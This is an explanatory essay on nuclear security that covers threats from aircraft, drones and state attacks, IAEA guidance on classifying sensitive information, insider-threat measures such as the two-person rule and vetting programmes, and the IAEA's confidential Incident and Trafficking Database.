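The danger from aircraft was clear long before 2001. In November 1972 three hijackers made an airliner circle the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into it, according to Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*. The Atomic Energy Commission said that a crash might have released only a little radiation, but the plant had to suspend operations.

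Hijackers are hard to place on a scale from weak to strong. The men who carried out the 2001 attacks carried small knives, and the guards at a nuclear plant could have stopped them at the gate. Once they controlled an airliner, only the state had any chance of stopping them. Airport checks and locked cockpit doors protect every possible target, so it would make little sense for each plant to build its own air defence.

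After a crash, however, the people at the plant have to put out the fire and keep the reactor cool. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, although it still classed this as beyond the design basis. This requirement matches the division of work that the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, which seems the right one. The IAEA can recommend that states consider aircraft attacks, but it cannot make them require stronger buildings or keep fighter aircraft ready.

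### Drones

Drones are a harder case because a small group can afford them. NTI points out that they can bypass traditional barriers and that attackers could use them to watch a site, distract its guards or damage it directly. The IAEA's 2021 guide lists drones and missiles among possible stand-off weapons.

On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. The attack released no radiation. World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, praised the operator's response and said the country had never imagined an attack on Barakah. He expected further review of the layout of external power lines but saw no need for a big overhaul of safety standards.

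An operator can put nets over exposed equipment or keep backup generators far apart, but many countries allow only the police and armed forces to shoot down or jam drones. In those countries, the operator is vulnerable partly because of a law that the state could change. If the state keeps these powers for itself, it needs people close enough to use them, since a drone may arrive only minutes after anyone notices it. The IAEA can spread the lessons of Barakah, but it cannot intercept drones itself.

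### The occupation of Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA's guidance assumes that the state responsible for a nuclear site can send forces to defend it and inspectors to check it. Ukraine can do neither at its Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022 and still control it, including who can enter.

Much of the danger has come from damage outside the plant. The reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. By early June 2026, the main 750-kilovolt line had been out of service for more than two months. When the only remaining backup line then failed, the plant lost all outside power for the 17th time since the war began and had to rely on diesel generators.

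The IAEA has kept staff at the plant since September 2022, so other countries have a source of information besides the two armies. It has also negotiated local ceasefires so that engineers can repair power lines. The sixth was complicated because the damage was on high pylons in the Dnipro River, across the front line, and both sides had to agree on exact times and coordinates. By September the agency had arranged a seventh, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

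These achievements went beyond what any guidance document called for. But each ceasefire needed the consent of both armies, and the IAEA could neither make Russia leave nor prevent further attacks on power lines.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had built Fordow inside a mountain, far more protection than the Atomic Energy Commission thought reasonable to require of an American power company. The United States attacked it with some of its heaviest conventional bombs. In a second war in 2026, drones caused damage in the area of Iran's Bushehr power station, again without a release of radiation.

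Iran was responsible for defending its nuclear sites, but its air defences could not stop the attacks on them. The IAEA could report on radiation and call for restraint, but it could not protect the sites, even though its inspectors had been visiting them.

The bombing also made theft harder to rule out. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, many times the Category I threshold. Iran may have guarded the material well throughout, but outsiders had less reason to be confident of it. In September 2026 Grossi was still trying to restore cooperation.

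### Whether the guidance should cover state attackers

The IAEA's 2021 guide lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as examples of potential adversaries. NTI argues that this focus is no longer enough. It acknowledges that attacks by states are outside the agency's traditional remit, but wants nuclear security to account for them because facilities may be deliberate targets and their staff may work under extreme stress.

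States have good reasons to keep foreign armies out of the design basis threat. Operators could not defend against an army, and states would have to discuss their air defences with companies and regulators. The law of war governs the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, and the Amended Convention excludes them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, but it does not mention enrichment plants, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Revising INFCIRC/225 requires consensus among states that include Russia, Israel and the United States, any of which could object to a text that seemed to describe its own forces.

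Another, less convincing worry is that advice on surviving an attack might make such attacks seem normal. Hospitals also prepare for war, and doing so doesn't make it lawful to bomb them.

NTI's actual proposals avoid most of these problems. The minimum threat it proposes that operators defend against does not include a foreign army. For larger crises, it asks governments and operators to plan for the loss of outside power, backup system failures, staff shortages and long interruptions to inspections. It also recommends moving spent fuel into dry storage promptly where feasible, so that less fuel depends on pumps for cooling.

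These measures would help at a site like Zaporizhzhia without requiring anyone to defeat an army. They may also be easier to agree on, because a power cut needs the same preparations whether a storm or a missile causes it. The approved plan for Revision 6 already includes keeping sites secure through a pandemic, so the drafters could add other long disruptions without naming an attacker.

A foreign intelligence service might bribe an employee or break into a computer network instead of using military force, and an operator can do a good deal to prevent both. The guidance should therefore hold operators responsible for defending against any method they could reasonably stop, even when a government uses it.

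## What must be kept secret and how it is classified

An attacker who knows a site well may get further than a stronger one who does not. States therefore need to protect information about their nuclear sites as well as the sites themselves. Much of this information is mundane, such as guard rosters, wiring diagrams and lists of people allowed into a storage area. Guards, engineers and inspectors need it for their work, so a state has to decide both what to keep secret and who may see it.

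The IAEA's current published guidance is *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* (2015). Its replacement, NST070, was still an unpublished draft in 2026. States commented on a draft titled *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2024), but the latest draft is titled *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025). The new title contains a phrase that Rosatom had cited when it asked for the old title back.

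### Useful to an attacker

Information is sensitive if its disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. Applying this test requires looking at a document as an attacker would. A plant's engineers may see little value in the settings of a safety control system, but an attacker might find a weakness in them. The IAEA advises protecting information according to the worst consequence its compromise could have, even if its owner thinks it trivial.

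Sensitive information therefore differs from state secrets in general, which governments grade by harm to the state as a whole. NATO similarly grades its secrets by harm to the alliance, from "detrimental" to "exceptionally grave damage". A diplomat's notes on a trade negotiation can be a state secret but useless to someone trying to steal plutonium, while a private company's alarm wiring can be sensitive even if no government official has ever seen it.

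Restricted Data, a category in the US Atomic Energy Act, covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the material they need and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Much of this knowledge would help someone build a bomb anywhere, whereas sensitive information would mostly help someone attack a particular site or shipment. The 2015 guide mixed the two kinds by listing weapon design information and the location of a nuclear weapon as examples of what might help an adversary. The new draft still mentions improvised nuclear devices but drops both examples.

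Commercial secrets, such as the price a plant pays for fuel, are outside the guide's scope unless they also affect nuclear security. The design of a new reactor may be very valuable to a competitor, but the IAEA also lists it as sensitive because an attacker could use it to find ways to compromise the plant.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three aims:

- **Confidentiality** means that unauthorized people do not learn the information. For example, an attacker should not know how many guards work the night shift.
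- **Integrity** means that the information is accurate and complete. An insider who adds an accomplice to the access list for a plutonium store may reveal no secrets, but the accomplice can now walk in.
- **Availability** means that authorized people and systems can get the information when they need it. In an example from StJohn-Green, an attacker uses radio interference to delay the signal that raises a vehicle barrier, and drives through before it arrives.

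These aims can conflict. For example, a locked cabinet protects a contingency plan from theft, but a duty officer who cannot find the key cannot read the plan. Under the draft, integrity and availability should take priority if losing them would do more harm than disclosure.

StJohn-Green criticises No. 23-G for concentrating on locking documents away. This is a little unfair, since the 2015 guide asked organisations to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but its classification scheme did focus on disclosure. A label such as "secret" suits a guard roster better than a temperature reading, which might be harmless to publish but dangerous to falsify. The draft suggests that states could use one label for all three aims, give each aim its own grade (such as "Secret-C, Confidential-I, Restricted-A") or let software handle the details. Staff learn little from a single label about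 what to do, and separate grades may confuse them.

### The three example levels

The IAEA offers three levels as an example and leaves states free to use their own. It keeps the names that Australia wanted to change. Each level has a long list of possible harms, including these:

| Level | Damage an attacker could do with the information | Other harms from compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Grave damage to a facility or shipment | Direct threat to life; serious damage to relations between governments |
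| Confidential | Serious damage | Help with serious crimes; severe financial harm to a major organisation |
| Restricted | Significant damage | Substantial distress to individuals; a weaker government position in negotiations |

Many states also have a "top secret" level, but the civil nuclear sector almost never uses it. The draft makes an exception for cases such as highly sensitive intelligence about a specific and imminent threat.

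The guide does not define "grave", "serious" or "significant", so two states could classify the same document at different levels. Most of the harms in the last column would apply to any government's secrets.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose an inspector reports that the cameras in a plutonium store take two minutes to restart after a power cut. The operator first has to identify the report as sensitive. That is easy here, because weaknesses in security are one of the 12 types of information in the draft's main list. The others are:

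- security measures, including guards;
- the quantity and form of material in use or storage;
- the same details for material in transport;
- facility operations that someone could misuse;
- the places where sensitive information is stored;
- passwords and details of important computer systems;
- information those systems need to work correctly;
- contingency plans;
- personal information about staff and contractors;
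- threat assessments and security alerts;
- historical information on any of these subjects.

The operator next judges what an attacker could do with the report and assigns it a classification level, following the regulator's guidance. Knowing about the two unwatched minutes could help someone steal enough plutonium for a bomb, so "secret" seems reasonable. Until the operator does this, staff should handle the report cautiously.

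Only people who need the report for their work should see it. The head of security and the technician who will fix the cameras need it, but most guards need only an instruction to check the store during a power cut. The technician may need permission to read the report but not to change it. The operator keeps a list of everyone with access, vets people more thoroughly for access to higher levels, and withdraws access when they no longer need it.

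The report carries a label with its classification level and any further restriction, such as "not releasable to foreign nationals". Staff keep it in a safe or encrypt it.

Sharing is harder, because the cameras' manufacturer may need the details but be based abroad, beyond the reach of national law. The state can make an agreement with the other government, require the company to keep a local office, or have the operator impose security terms by contract. One central office should answer public requests for the report. Otherwise, someone could send similar requests to several departments and learn more from the combined answers than any one department meant to reveal.

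StJohn-Green points out that the report may still be sensitive after the cameras are fixed, because other plants may use the same equipment and an attacker could exploit the fault there. The report's classification level should come down only after someone has checked this. When nobody needs the report any more, the operator archives it or destroys it so thoroughly that nobody could recover it while it might still be sensitive. If that could be decades, any encryption used for this purpose has to last as long, and the IAEA warns that quantum computers might break some current methods.

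A leaked report calls for a different response from stolen plutonium, which police can recover. A thief can copy a report without removing the original, so the operator has to make the copied information less useful, for instance by replacing the cameras it describes or giving them backup power. Raising the report's classification level after it has circulated widely would achieve little.

### Public facts and secret details

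The draft also has a table of examples covering 15 areas. Many subjects have a public part and a secret one:

| Subject | Usually not sensitive | Usually sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | The existence of a guard force | Numbers on each shift and weapons at a site |
| Contingency plans | The existence of a plan | What the plan contains |
| Security exercises | That an exercise took place | The scenario and results |
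| Site layout | The boundary on a general map | Drawings of storage rooms and vital areas |
| Radioactive waste | Total quantities and storage sites | What a particular building contains |

Publishing the general facts can reassure the public and may deter attackers. National security regulations are normally public too, but the IAEA considers that a regulator's guidance on how to follow them may be sensitive if it describes equipment or procedures.

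### Harmless facts that add up

Some information becomes sensitive only in combination. Suppose a manufacturer's brochure gives the time a security door resists power tools, a builder's website shows the same model of door on a plutonium store, and a map shows that the nearest armed police are 20 minutes away. Together, these facts let an attacker estimate whether the door would hold until the police arrived.

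The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised this problem in its comments on NST070, and the IAEA accepted the point. The draft now advises considering a higher level for combined information, even if the individual pieces are less sensitive. No. 23-G had mentioned the problem only briefly. According to StJohn-Green, the problem is becoming more serious because AI models can quickly assemble scattered public data and infer what is missing.

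The state can't do much about the brochure or the map, because classifying information that is already public may be impractical. It also can't sensibly classify every fact that might help an attacker, because almost any fact about a site could be part of some plan. It is better to look for a connecting fact that the operator can control, in this case the builder's photograph, which the construction contract could have prohibited. If the photograph is already online, the operator may have to strengthen the door or add an earlier alarm.

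A higher classification level makes more sense for collections that the operator creates itself. A database of every repair to a site's alarms deserves more protection than a single repair note because stealing it would reveal the whole pattern of repairs.

### Labels on transport packages

Safety rules can require information to be public even when it would help a thief. For example, the package labels that Japan's regulator mentioned in its comments on the draft can show how radioactive the contents are and include a UN number, a code for the type of dangerous goods.

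More than half of all thefts reported to the IAEA's incident database since 1995 occurred during transport, according to an IAEA official quoted in Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*. The figure does not show how many of the thieves used labels to choose their targets.

A readable label is safer than a secret code that only the emergency services could look up, because the first person to reach a crashed truck might be a passing driver, or a firefighter without a working connection. The label helps a thief only if he is already close to the package, and the state can make it less likely that he gets that close by keeping the route, timing and escort secret.

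Such secrets may matter for only a few hours, and elaborate procedures could stop a convoy from communicating in time. The IAEA therefore allows code words on open channels when stronger measures are impractical, but warns that listeners may guess their meaning from context.

### Secrets received from other states

Fundamental Principle L of the Amended Convention, on information that could help an attacker, covers only confidentiality. The guidance adds integrity and availability.

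Article 6 covers information that a state receives in confidence under the treaty, either from another party or through an activity that implements the treaty. The state "shall" take appropriate measures to protect it, consistent with its national law. It may pass on another party's information only with that party's consent. A state may refuse to provide information on security grounds or if its own law forbids disclosure.

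The wording gives states a firmer duty to protect each other's secrets than their own, since Principle L, like most of the twelve principles, uses "should". This is sensible, because a government will share little information if it expects the recipient to leak it. The reference to national law is a weak point, because many countries let citizens request official documents, and in some of them a classification mark does not automatically prevent release. The IAEA advises states to settle such questions in an agreement before they exchange information.

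### The restricted handbook

The IAEA has restricted at least one of its own guidance documents. Its catalogue marks the *Handbook on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2002), a 186-page technical document, as "Restricted". The entry gives no reason, but the most likely explanation is that a manual on protecting a site can also show readers how to look for weaknesses.

Anyone can now download its successor, the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021), which explains how to design and evaluate a protection system. The IAEA describes this book as an update of the restricted one, so it now publishes detailed guidance on a subject it once restricted. It may have removed some sensitive passages or decided that the general engineering did not need protection.

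The 2002 handbook is a precedent for giving some technical guidance only to a limited readership while keeping the main recommendations public. But people outside that readership cannot learn from the guidance or point out mistakes in it.

### What secrecy costs

The IAEA warns that withholding design information can make systems less safe or harder to operate. For example, engineers who never hear about a weakness may build it into the next plant. The IAEA also acknowledges that sharing news of an incident quickly may be worth the greater risk of a leak if it prevents more serious harm. Overclassification wastes money too, and the IAEA warned in 2015 that it can make classification labels less meaningful to the people who use them.

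Secrecy can also hide failures. Suppose guards lose a mock attack because half their radios do not work. A report on the exercise could help an attacker until the operator replaces the radios, but after that, releasing it might mainly embarrass the operator and the regulator. An official who wanted to keep it secret could still classify it as "Restricted", one of the example levels. That level covers information whose compromise would undermine the management of the public sector or impede government policy, which could describe almost any embarrassing report.

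No. 23-G told organisations to report information security incidents even when they were embarrassing. The draft replaces this with advice to report incidents "regardless of the cause". Both passages cover reporting breaches, but neither covers classifying information about failures. An American executive order of 2009 forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of the law or prevent embarrassment. The IAEA's advice on classification would be stronger with a similar rule.

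The case for secrecy is strongest for current details of a particular site, such as the number of guards on tonight's shift, which is valuable to an attacker and almost useless to the public. It is much weaker for a fault that every affected site has repaired, because other operators could learn from it and the public could see how well the regulator had done its job.

Starting with caution makes sense because nobody can undo a leak. The IAEA recommends a default period for reviewing classifications, and a firm deadline would be particularly useful for reports of failures. Without one, an organisation embarrassed by a report has little reason to ask whether the report still needs to be secret.

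## Insiders and checks on trustworthiness

Guards, fences and secrecy rules keep people out, but a nuclear site has to let in the engineers, cleaners and guards who run it, and one of them could steal or damage what these measures protect. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, an Implementing Guide published in 2020 as No. 8-G (Rev. 1), explains what operators can do about this threat.

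An insider is anyone with authorized access to nuclear material, a facility or sensitive information who could commit or aid a malicious act. The word "could" makes the group very broad, so it includes contractors, visiting inspectors and firefighters as well as employees. Calling someone an insider is therefore not an accusation, and the guide uses "insider adversary" for a person who knowingly takes part in such an act.

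### Access, authority and knowledge

Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access to the material, the equipment or the computer network; authority to give orders that colleagues will follow; and knowledge of the weak points. One advantage may be enough to do harm. For example, a manager at headquarters who can rarely enter the plant might still issue a false delivery order that sends material to the wrong place.

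The guide divides insider adversaries by how far they are willing to go:

| Type | What the person does | What is likely to stop the person |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Gives information to another attacker and does nothing else | A high chance of being identified |
| Active, non-violent | Steals by stealth or deceit, or helps others by disabling alarms or opening doors | A challenge from colleagues or guards |
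| Active, violent | Does the same, but will also use force | An armed response, as for an outsider |

A non-violent insider might risk the act being detected, but probably not being identified. Such a person might leave a storeroom unlocked, since many people could have done that, but would not carry plutonium past a guard who knows them. The types can change, and a thief who starts out non-violent may use force when cornered. Unwitting insiders help an attacker without knowing it, for instance by clicking a link in a fake email.

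### Why guards and fences are not enough

Alarms and barriers are meant to give the police time to arrive, but an employee with the right badge gets past the fence and the outer door in seconds without setting off an alarm. If the employee also works in the strong room, there may be no delay at all.

An insider can also spread an attack over months. Someone could disable a sensor in March, wait to see whether anyone notices, and take the material in June. The guide says that a timeline of the attack, the usual tool for designing defences against outsiders, may not be relevant against insiders. It also advises planners to assume that someone on the response team could be the adversary, because a guard could invent an emergency to distract the others.

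Delay is weakest on computer networks, where a person with privileged access might damage several physically separate systems at once without leaving a desk. The IAEA therefore emphasizes prevention, detection and response more for these networks.

### Slow theft

Theft of nuclear material can be abrupt, with a significant quantity taken in a single act, or protracted, with repeated thefts of amounts too small for the plant's measurements to detect. In a protracted theft, the thief can carry each amount out of the gate when it is taken, or hide the material on the site and remove it all later.

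Suppose a plant's accounts cannot reliably detect a loss of less than 30 g of plutonium. A worker who took 20 g a week would have 2 kg, enough for Category I, in less than two years, but would have to get past the exit search 100 times. If each search had an independent 5% chance of finding the plutonium, the worker would have about a 0.6% chance of never being caught. However, the searches are unlikely to be independent, because a hiding place that works once may work every time. The operator should therefore vary the searches as well as repeat them.

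The best-known real case is Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Over several months in 1992, he stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which is usable in a weapon. He later told the American television programme *Frontline* that the institute's accounts allowed for some loss in processing, and that he took 50 to 70 g at a time to stay within that allowance. Each theft was a Category III quantity, but together they added up to Category II. The police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for an unrelated theft.

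Smirnov had no accomplices at the institute and needed no tools. A tighter loss allowance or a second person watching him weigh the material would have made the thefts harder to hide.

### Prevention

No. 8-G distinguishes preventive measures from protective ones, though many measures are both. Preventive measures reduce the number of possible adversaries and their opportunities, while protective measures detect and stop a malicious act once it has begun.

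Prevention starts before hiring, when the operator verifies an applicant's identity, work history and qualifications, then assesses their honesty and reliability. The assessment covers possible motives such as debt, drug dependency, a grievance or an extreme ideology, because an insider may act out of greed or revenge, or under blackmail.

After hiring, the operator limits what any one person can do. Employees see only the information they need and enter only the areas where they work, during their shifts. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task between people. One person might approve the removal of plutonium from a vault, a second carry it out and a third check the records. If one of them wanted to steal the plutonium, they would have to deceive or recruit the other two.

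When a person's job ends, the operator also has to end their access by cancelling their badge and computer accounts and changing any codes they knew.

The guide recommends treating staff well, with good working conditions, recognition and help with money or health problems. It also says staff should be able to report odd behaviour without fear of punishment. As an example of this going badly wrong, NTI cites a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, an American nuclear weapons site, who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, a sexual assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. Guards who expect reprisals are unlikely to report a colleague who is stealing.

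### Detection and the two-person rule

Access records can reveal an unscheduled visit to a vault or repeated wrong codes. Material accounting shows whether the quantities of nuclear material still match the records. The guide recommends placing metal detectors next to radiation detectors at exits, since a thief might hide the radiation with metal shielding. Searches should continue during evacuations, because a thief could set off a fire alarm to get out. On computer networks, the operator can set up false files and watch for anyone who tries to open them.

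A single sign may mean little. An inventory difference could be a measurement error and an open door could be carelessness, but both on the same night would deserve an investigation.

The two-person rule for inner areas requires more than the presence of two people. Both need an unobstructed view of each other and of the material, and enough technical training to recognise a wrong step, so a guard who knows no chemistry cannot properly watch a chemist. They must also be able to report a problem in time for someone to prevent the theft.

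The rule weakens as the two people come to trust each other, so managers should rotate the pairs whenever possible. This may be difficult at a small site with only three or four qualified people.

The two-person rule also fails if both people take part in the theft. Testing a site against every possible conspiracy is impractical, since 200 insiders can form 19,900 pairs. The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that make conspiracy difficult, such as separation of duties.

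### The sabotage at Doel-4

In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel-4, a power reactor in Belgium. The turbine overheated, and the repairs kept the reactor shut for about four months. The sabotage released no radiation. Investigators never identified the person responsible.

They did discover, according to NTI, that two employees with access to vital plant systems had left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Both left before the sabotage, so this does not explain it, but it shows that people the plant trusted with vital systems could later become dangerous.

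The Doel-4 saboteur fits the guide's description of a non-violent insider who accepts detection but avoids identification. The damage was noticed quickly, but by then the saboteur was one of many people who could have been near the turbine. Under the guide, a response to this type of insider succeeds if it prevents the act or identifies the person, and the response at Doel-4 did neither.

Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and three-person rules. These measures seem well chosen because they would have made the act harder for anyone, whatever their motive or background.

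### The guidance on trustworthiness programmes

No. 8-G recommends checking people's trustworthiness but does not explain how. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee asked for a separate Technical Guidance document, with the working number NST065. *The Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2020) is the plan for that document.

Under the plan, a check can cover identity, employment, education, finances, behaviour, substance abuse, and medical and psychological condition. The plan sets no single interval for repeating checks. Reassessment can be continuous, periodic or prompted by a change in the person's life, such as a conviction, a large debt, an illness or a long absence. No. 8-G adds that network administrators and people who handle nuclear material should have more frequent and thorough checks than staff in human resources.

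The plan also lets each state choose who decides. It gives roles to regulators, police and operators. This division makes sense because the police have access to criminal records and the operator sees how a person behaves at work. If doubts arise, the operator can reduce or suspend a person's access during an inquiry and restore it afterwards.

The plan's safeguards for workers include informed consent, an appeals process, support at work and protection for whistle-blowers. Consent may not mean much if workers lose their jobs for refusing. Appeals are difficult when the evidence comes from secret intelligence, because a worker cannot answer an allegation without knowing what it is. A state could let an independent reviewer with clearance see the evidence, much as cleared auditors can examine a secret threat statement.

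National privacy law can limit these checks. If a country bars employers from seeing medical records, for example, an operator there will have to rely more on supervisors and the two-person rule. A file of employees' debts and illnesses would also be very useful to a blackmailer. The plan calls for rules on how screeners protect personal data and on liability for leaks.

The IAEA aimed to publish its guide *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* in 2023, but the draft reached its second committee review only in October 2024, according to WNTI's library. The finished version has 52 pages and also covers remote access to digital assets. It is dated 2026, and booksellers' publication dates range from March to July of that year.

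### Fairness and false alarms

The obvious objection to such programmes is that they penalise people who have done nothing wrong. Debt, depression and an unpopular political opinion are common among honest employees. Foreign staff may also fare worse because their records are harder to check. The plan for NST065 lists foreign personnel and differences in national culture among its specific challenges.

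False alarms make this worse because insider adversaries are rare. Suppose a check flags 90% of adversaries and 2% of honest workers. At a site with 2,000 workers, it would flag about 40 honest people even if nobody were planning a theft. If one worker were planning a theft, the check would probably flag that person too, but a flagged worker would still be about 98% likely to be innocent.

A participant quoted in ATARC's *Insider Risk 2025 Update* (2025), a white paper by American practitioners from outside the nuclear field, acknowledged that "Human phenomena aren't predictable, not 100%." The paper also describes organisations extending their insider programmes from cleared staff to contractors and research partners. This wider coverage may catch more adversaries, but it will also produce more false alarms.

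One reply is that a flag does not have to lead to punishment. When the checks protect enough plutonium for a bomb, 40 mistakes may be acceptable if a supervisor only asks a few questions or moves someone to other work for a month, but not if each mistake ends a career. Harsh consequences would also defeat the purpose of the checks, because employees would hide their debts and illnesses instead of asking for help.

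Much of the protection against insiders does not require predicting anyone's behaviour. Exit searches, separation of duties and the two-person rule apply to everyone in an area, so they single out nobody. They also work against a person who has passed every vetting check. Vetting is still worth doing, particularly for the few jobs with the most access, but an operator should not rely on it where having a second person present would be enough.

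### How many thefts involve insiders

According to NTI, insiders had some part in almost all the nuclear thefts and acts of sabotage "in which details are known". Those cases are not a random sample, so the pattern may not hold for the others.

The selection could exaggerate the role of insiders, because if a gang steals a truck and disappears, nobody learns who they were and the case isn't counted. There may be many such cases. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026), states reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material between 1993 and 2025, and more often than not the stolen radioactive material was never recovered. Most of these cases probably have little to do with bombs, but they show how often the details stay unknown.

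Some insiders may go undetected, because a careful employee who steals less than the accounts can detect leaves no case to document. Smirnov's thefts came to light only because of his acquaintances. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats* mentions fissile material that has ended up in unknown hands, and some of it may have come from people like him.

NTI's wording, "involved some insiders", is also broad, since it could include someone who only passed on a guard schedule. Even if the claim is exactly right, guards and fences may still be worth the money. Outsiders may be rare in the record because the fences deter them.

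NTI's claim is therefore good evidence that insiders are a serious danger, but a state cannot use it to estimate what share of future thefts insiders will commit. The practical case for insider measures does not depend on that share, since Smirnov and the Doel-4 saboteur both succeeded at sites that had guards.

### The pledge and the proposed requirement

At the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, the United States sponsored a joint statement on insiders, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) describes as a call to strengthen IAEA guidelines and training. The IAEA later circulated it as INFCIRC/908. According to the *INFCIRC/908 2021 Newsletter* (2021) from FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator, subscribers make two main commitments, which are to support an advanced IAEA training course for practitioners and to put in place risk-based measures against insiders. Neither commitment is legally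 binding.

Sources differ on how many subscribers the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* has, partly because the number has grown. The original circular lists 27 states and INTERPOL. *International Symposium on Insider Threat Mitigation*, a paper about a March 2019 meeting, gives the number as 29 states. The U.S. Department of Energy has since reported that seven more have joined, which would make 34 if it was counting from the original 27. NTI's 2026 paper gives both "more than 30" and "more than two dozen", and the first is probably closer.

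In August 2024 the United States sent the IAEA a revised text. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024) lists 14 other states supporting it, including Lithuania and Slovakia, which were not on the first list. Japan and the United Kingdom are no longer listed.

According to NTI, the subscribers include most countries with weapons-usable material. But six of the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) were not among the original 27.

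NTI wants to move insider threat mitigation from a pledge into INFCIRC/225, where it would apply to every state that uses the document. Revision 5 warns that insiders can bypass protection but covers the subject only briefly. NTI proposes a new paragraph under which states "should establish and maintain" insider threat mitigation programmes nationally, at each facility or both. The programmes would be documented, proportionate to the risk and regularly reviewed, with details drawn from INFCIRC/908 and No. 8-G.

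The paragraph would still be only a recommendation, and a state could satisfy it with documents that nobody uses. *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory on work at a research reactor, describes building a working programme as complex and continuous. Building one requires an understanding of human behaviour and of how material moves through the site, which a small operator may not have.

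Even so, the change seems worth making. Most of the measures already appear in the Series, but an operator can adopt a few of them without making anyone responsible for the whole. A regulator who asks to see the programme can at least find out who is in charge of it and when someone last tested it. NTI's proposed paragraph does not mention appeals or protection for whistle-blowers, and the wording should include both. Without them, a state could meet the new recommendation by watching its employees more closely while giving them less reason to report what they see.

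## Sharing incidents in confidence through the IAEA database

Guards and vetting sometimes fail, and radioactive material disappears. Other countries then want the details, since the material could turn up at their borders, but the state that lost it may not want to reveal a weakness in its security. Confidential incident reporting is a compromise in which organisations report their failures to a body they trust, which shares the details with a limited group and publishes only totals or general lessons. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) does this for nuclear and other radioactive material that is out of regulatory control.

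### Origins and membership

The database began as a response to the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling, in the 1990s. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), the Board of Governors asked for it in March 1995, and the agency invited states to start reporting that August. In 2000 the agency expanded the scope beyond trafficking to other unauthorized activities and events, so a state can report, for example, a radioactive source that a hospital has lost.

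Any state can join the database, even if it does not belong to the IAEA, and joining creates no duty to report. The International Peace Institute (2012) reported 111 member states in September 2010, and there were 145 by the end of 2025. Each member appoints a point of contact, an official who sends in the country's reports and passes other countries' reports to the police, customs and regulators at home. The contact needs security clearance and enough authority to get information from those bodies.

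### One report from start to finish

Suppose a factory checks its inventory and cannot find a gauge that contains radioactive caesium. The factory tells the regulator, the regulator tells the point of contact, and the contact asks the police what they know. The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours, but acknowledges in its guidelines that this is "rarely accomplished in practice". The contact first needs reliable information, and the police may share what they know only with prosecutors.

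The report has two parts. Part 1 gives the date and place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened, without personal information about suspects. Nobody knows yet whether the gauge was stolen or lost, so the contact chooses "missing" from the 14 types of incident.

The state might report in Part 2 that the storeroom had a broken lock. It can restrict this part while the police investigate, and other countries then learn only that a gauge is missing. The IAEA also leaves a restricted Part 2 out of its analysis. It notifies the other points of contact, and one in a neighbouring country asks customs officers to watch for the gauge.

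Eight months later, police find the gauge in a scrapyard across the border. The thief had wanted the metal and did not know the gauge was radioactive. The state updates its report from "missing" to "theft" and records the recovery. The IAEA includes the case in its analysis for members and, early the next year, counts it in the totals in the public fact sheet. A reader of the fact sheet cannot tell which factory lost the gauge or how.

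The IAEA gives each group of readers a different amount of information:

| Reader | Incident reports | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Participating states | Both parts, unless the reporting state restricts Part 2 | Quarterly bulletins and a fuller report every two years |
| International organisations, such as INTERPOL | Part 1 only | Quarterly bulletins |
| The public | None | Totals in the yearly fact sheet and other IAEA reports |

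The IAEA's safeguards department and emergency centre have the same access to incident reports as participating states. A state may publish its own reports but should not publish another state's without consent.

### The totals

The fact sheet of March 2026 counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives the number in each of the IAEA's three groups:

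| Group | Link with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| II | Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Trafficking means moving or trading the material intentionally and without authorization. Malicious use means using it to harm people, the economy or the environment.

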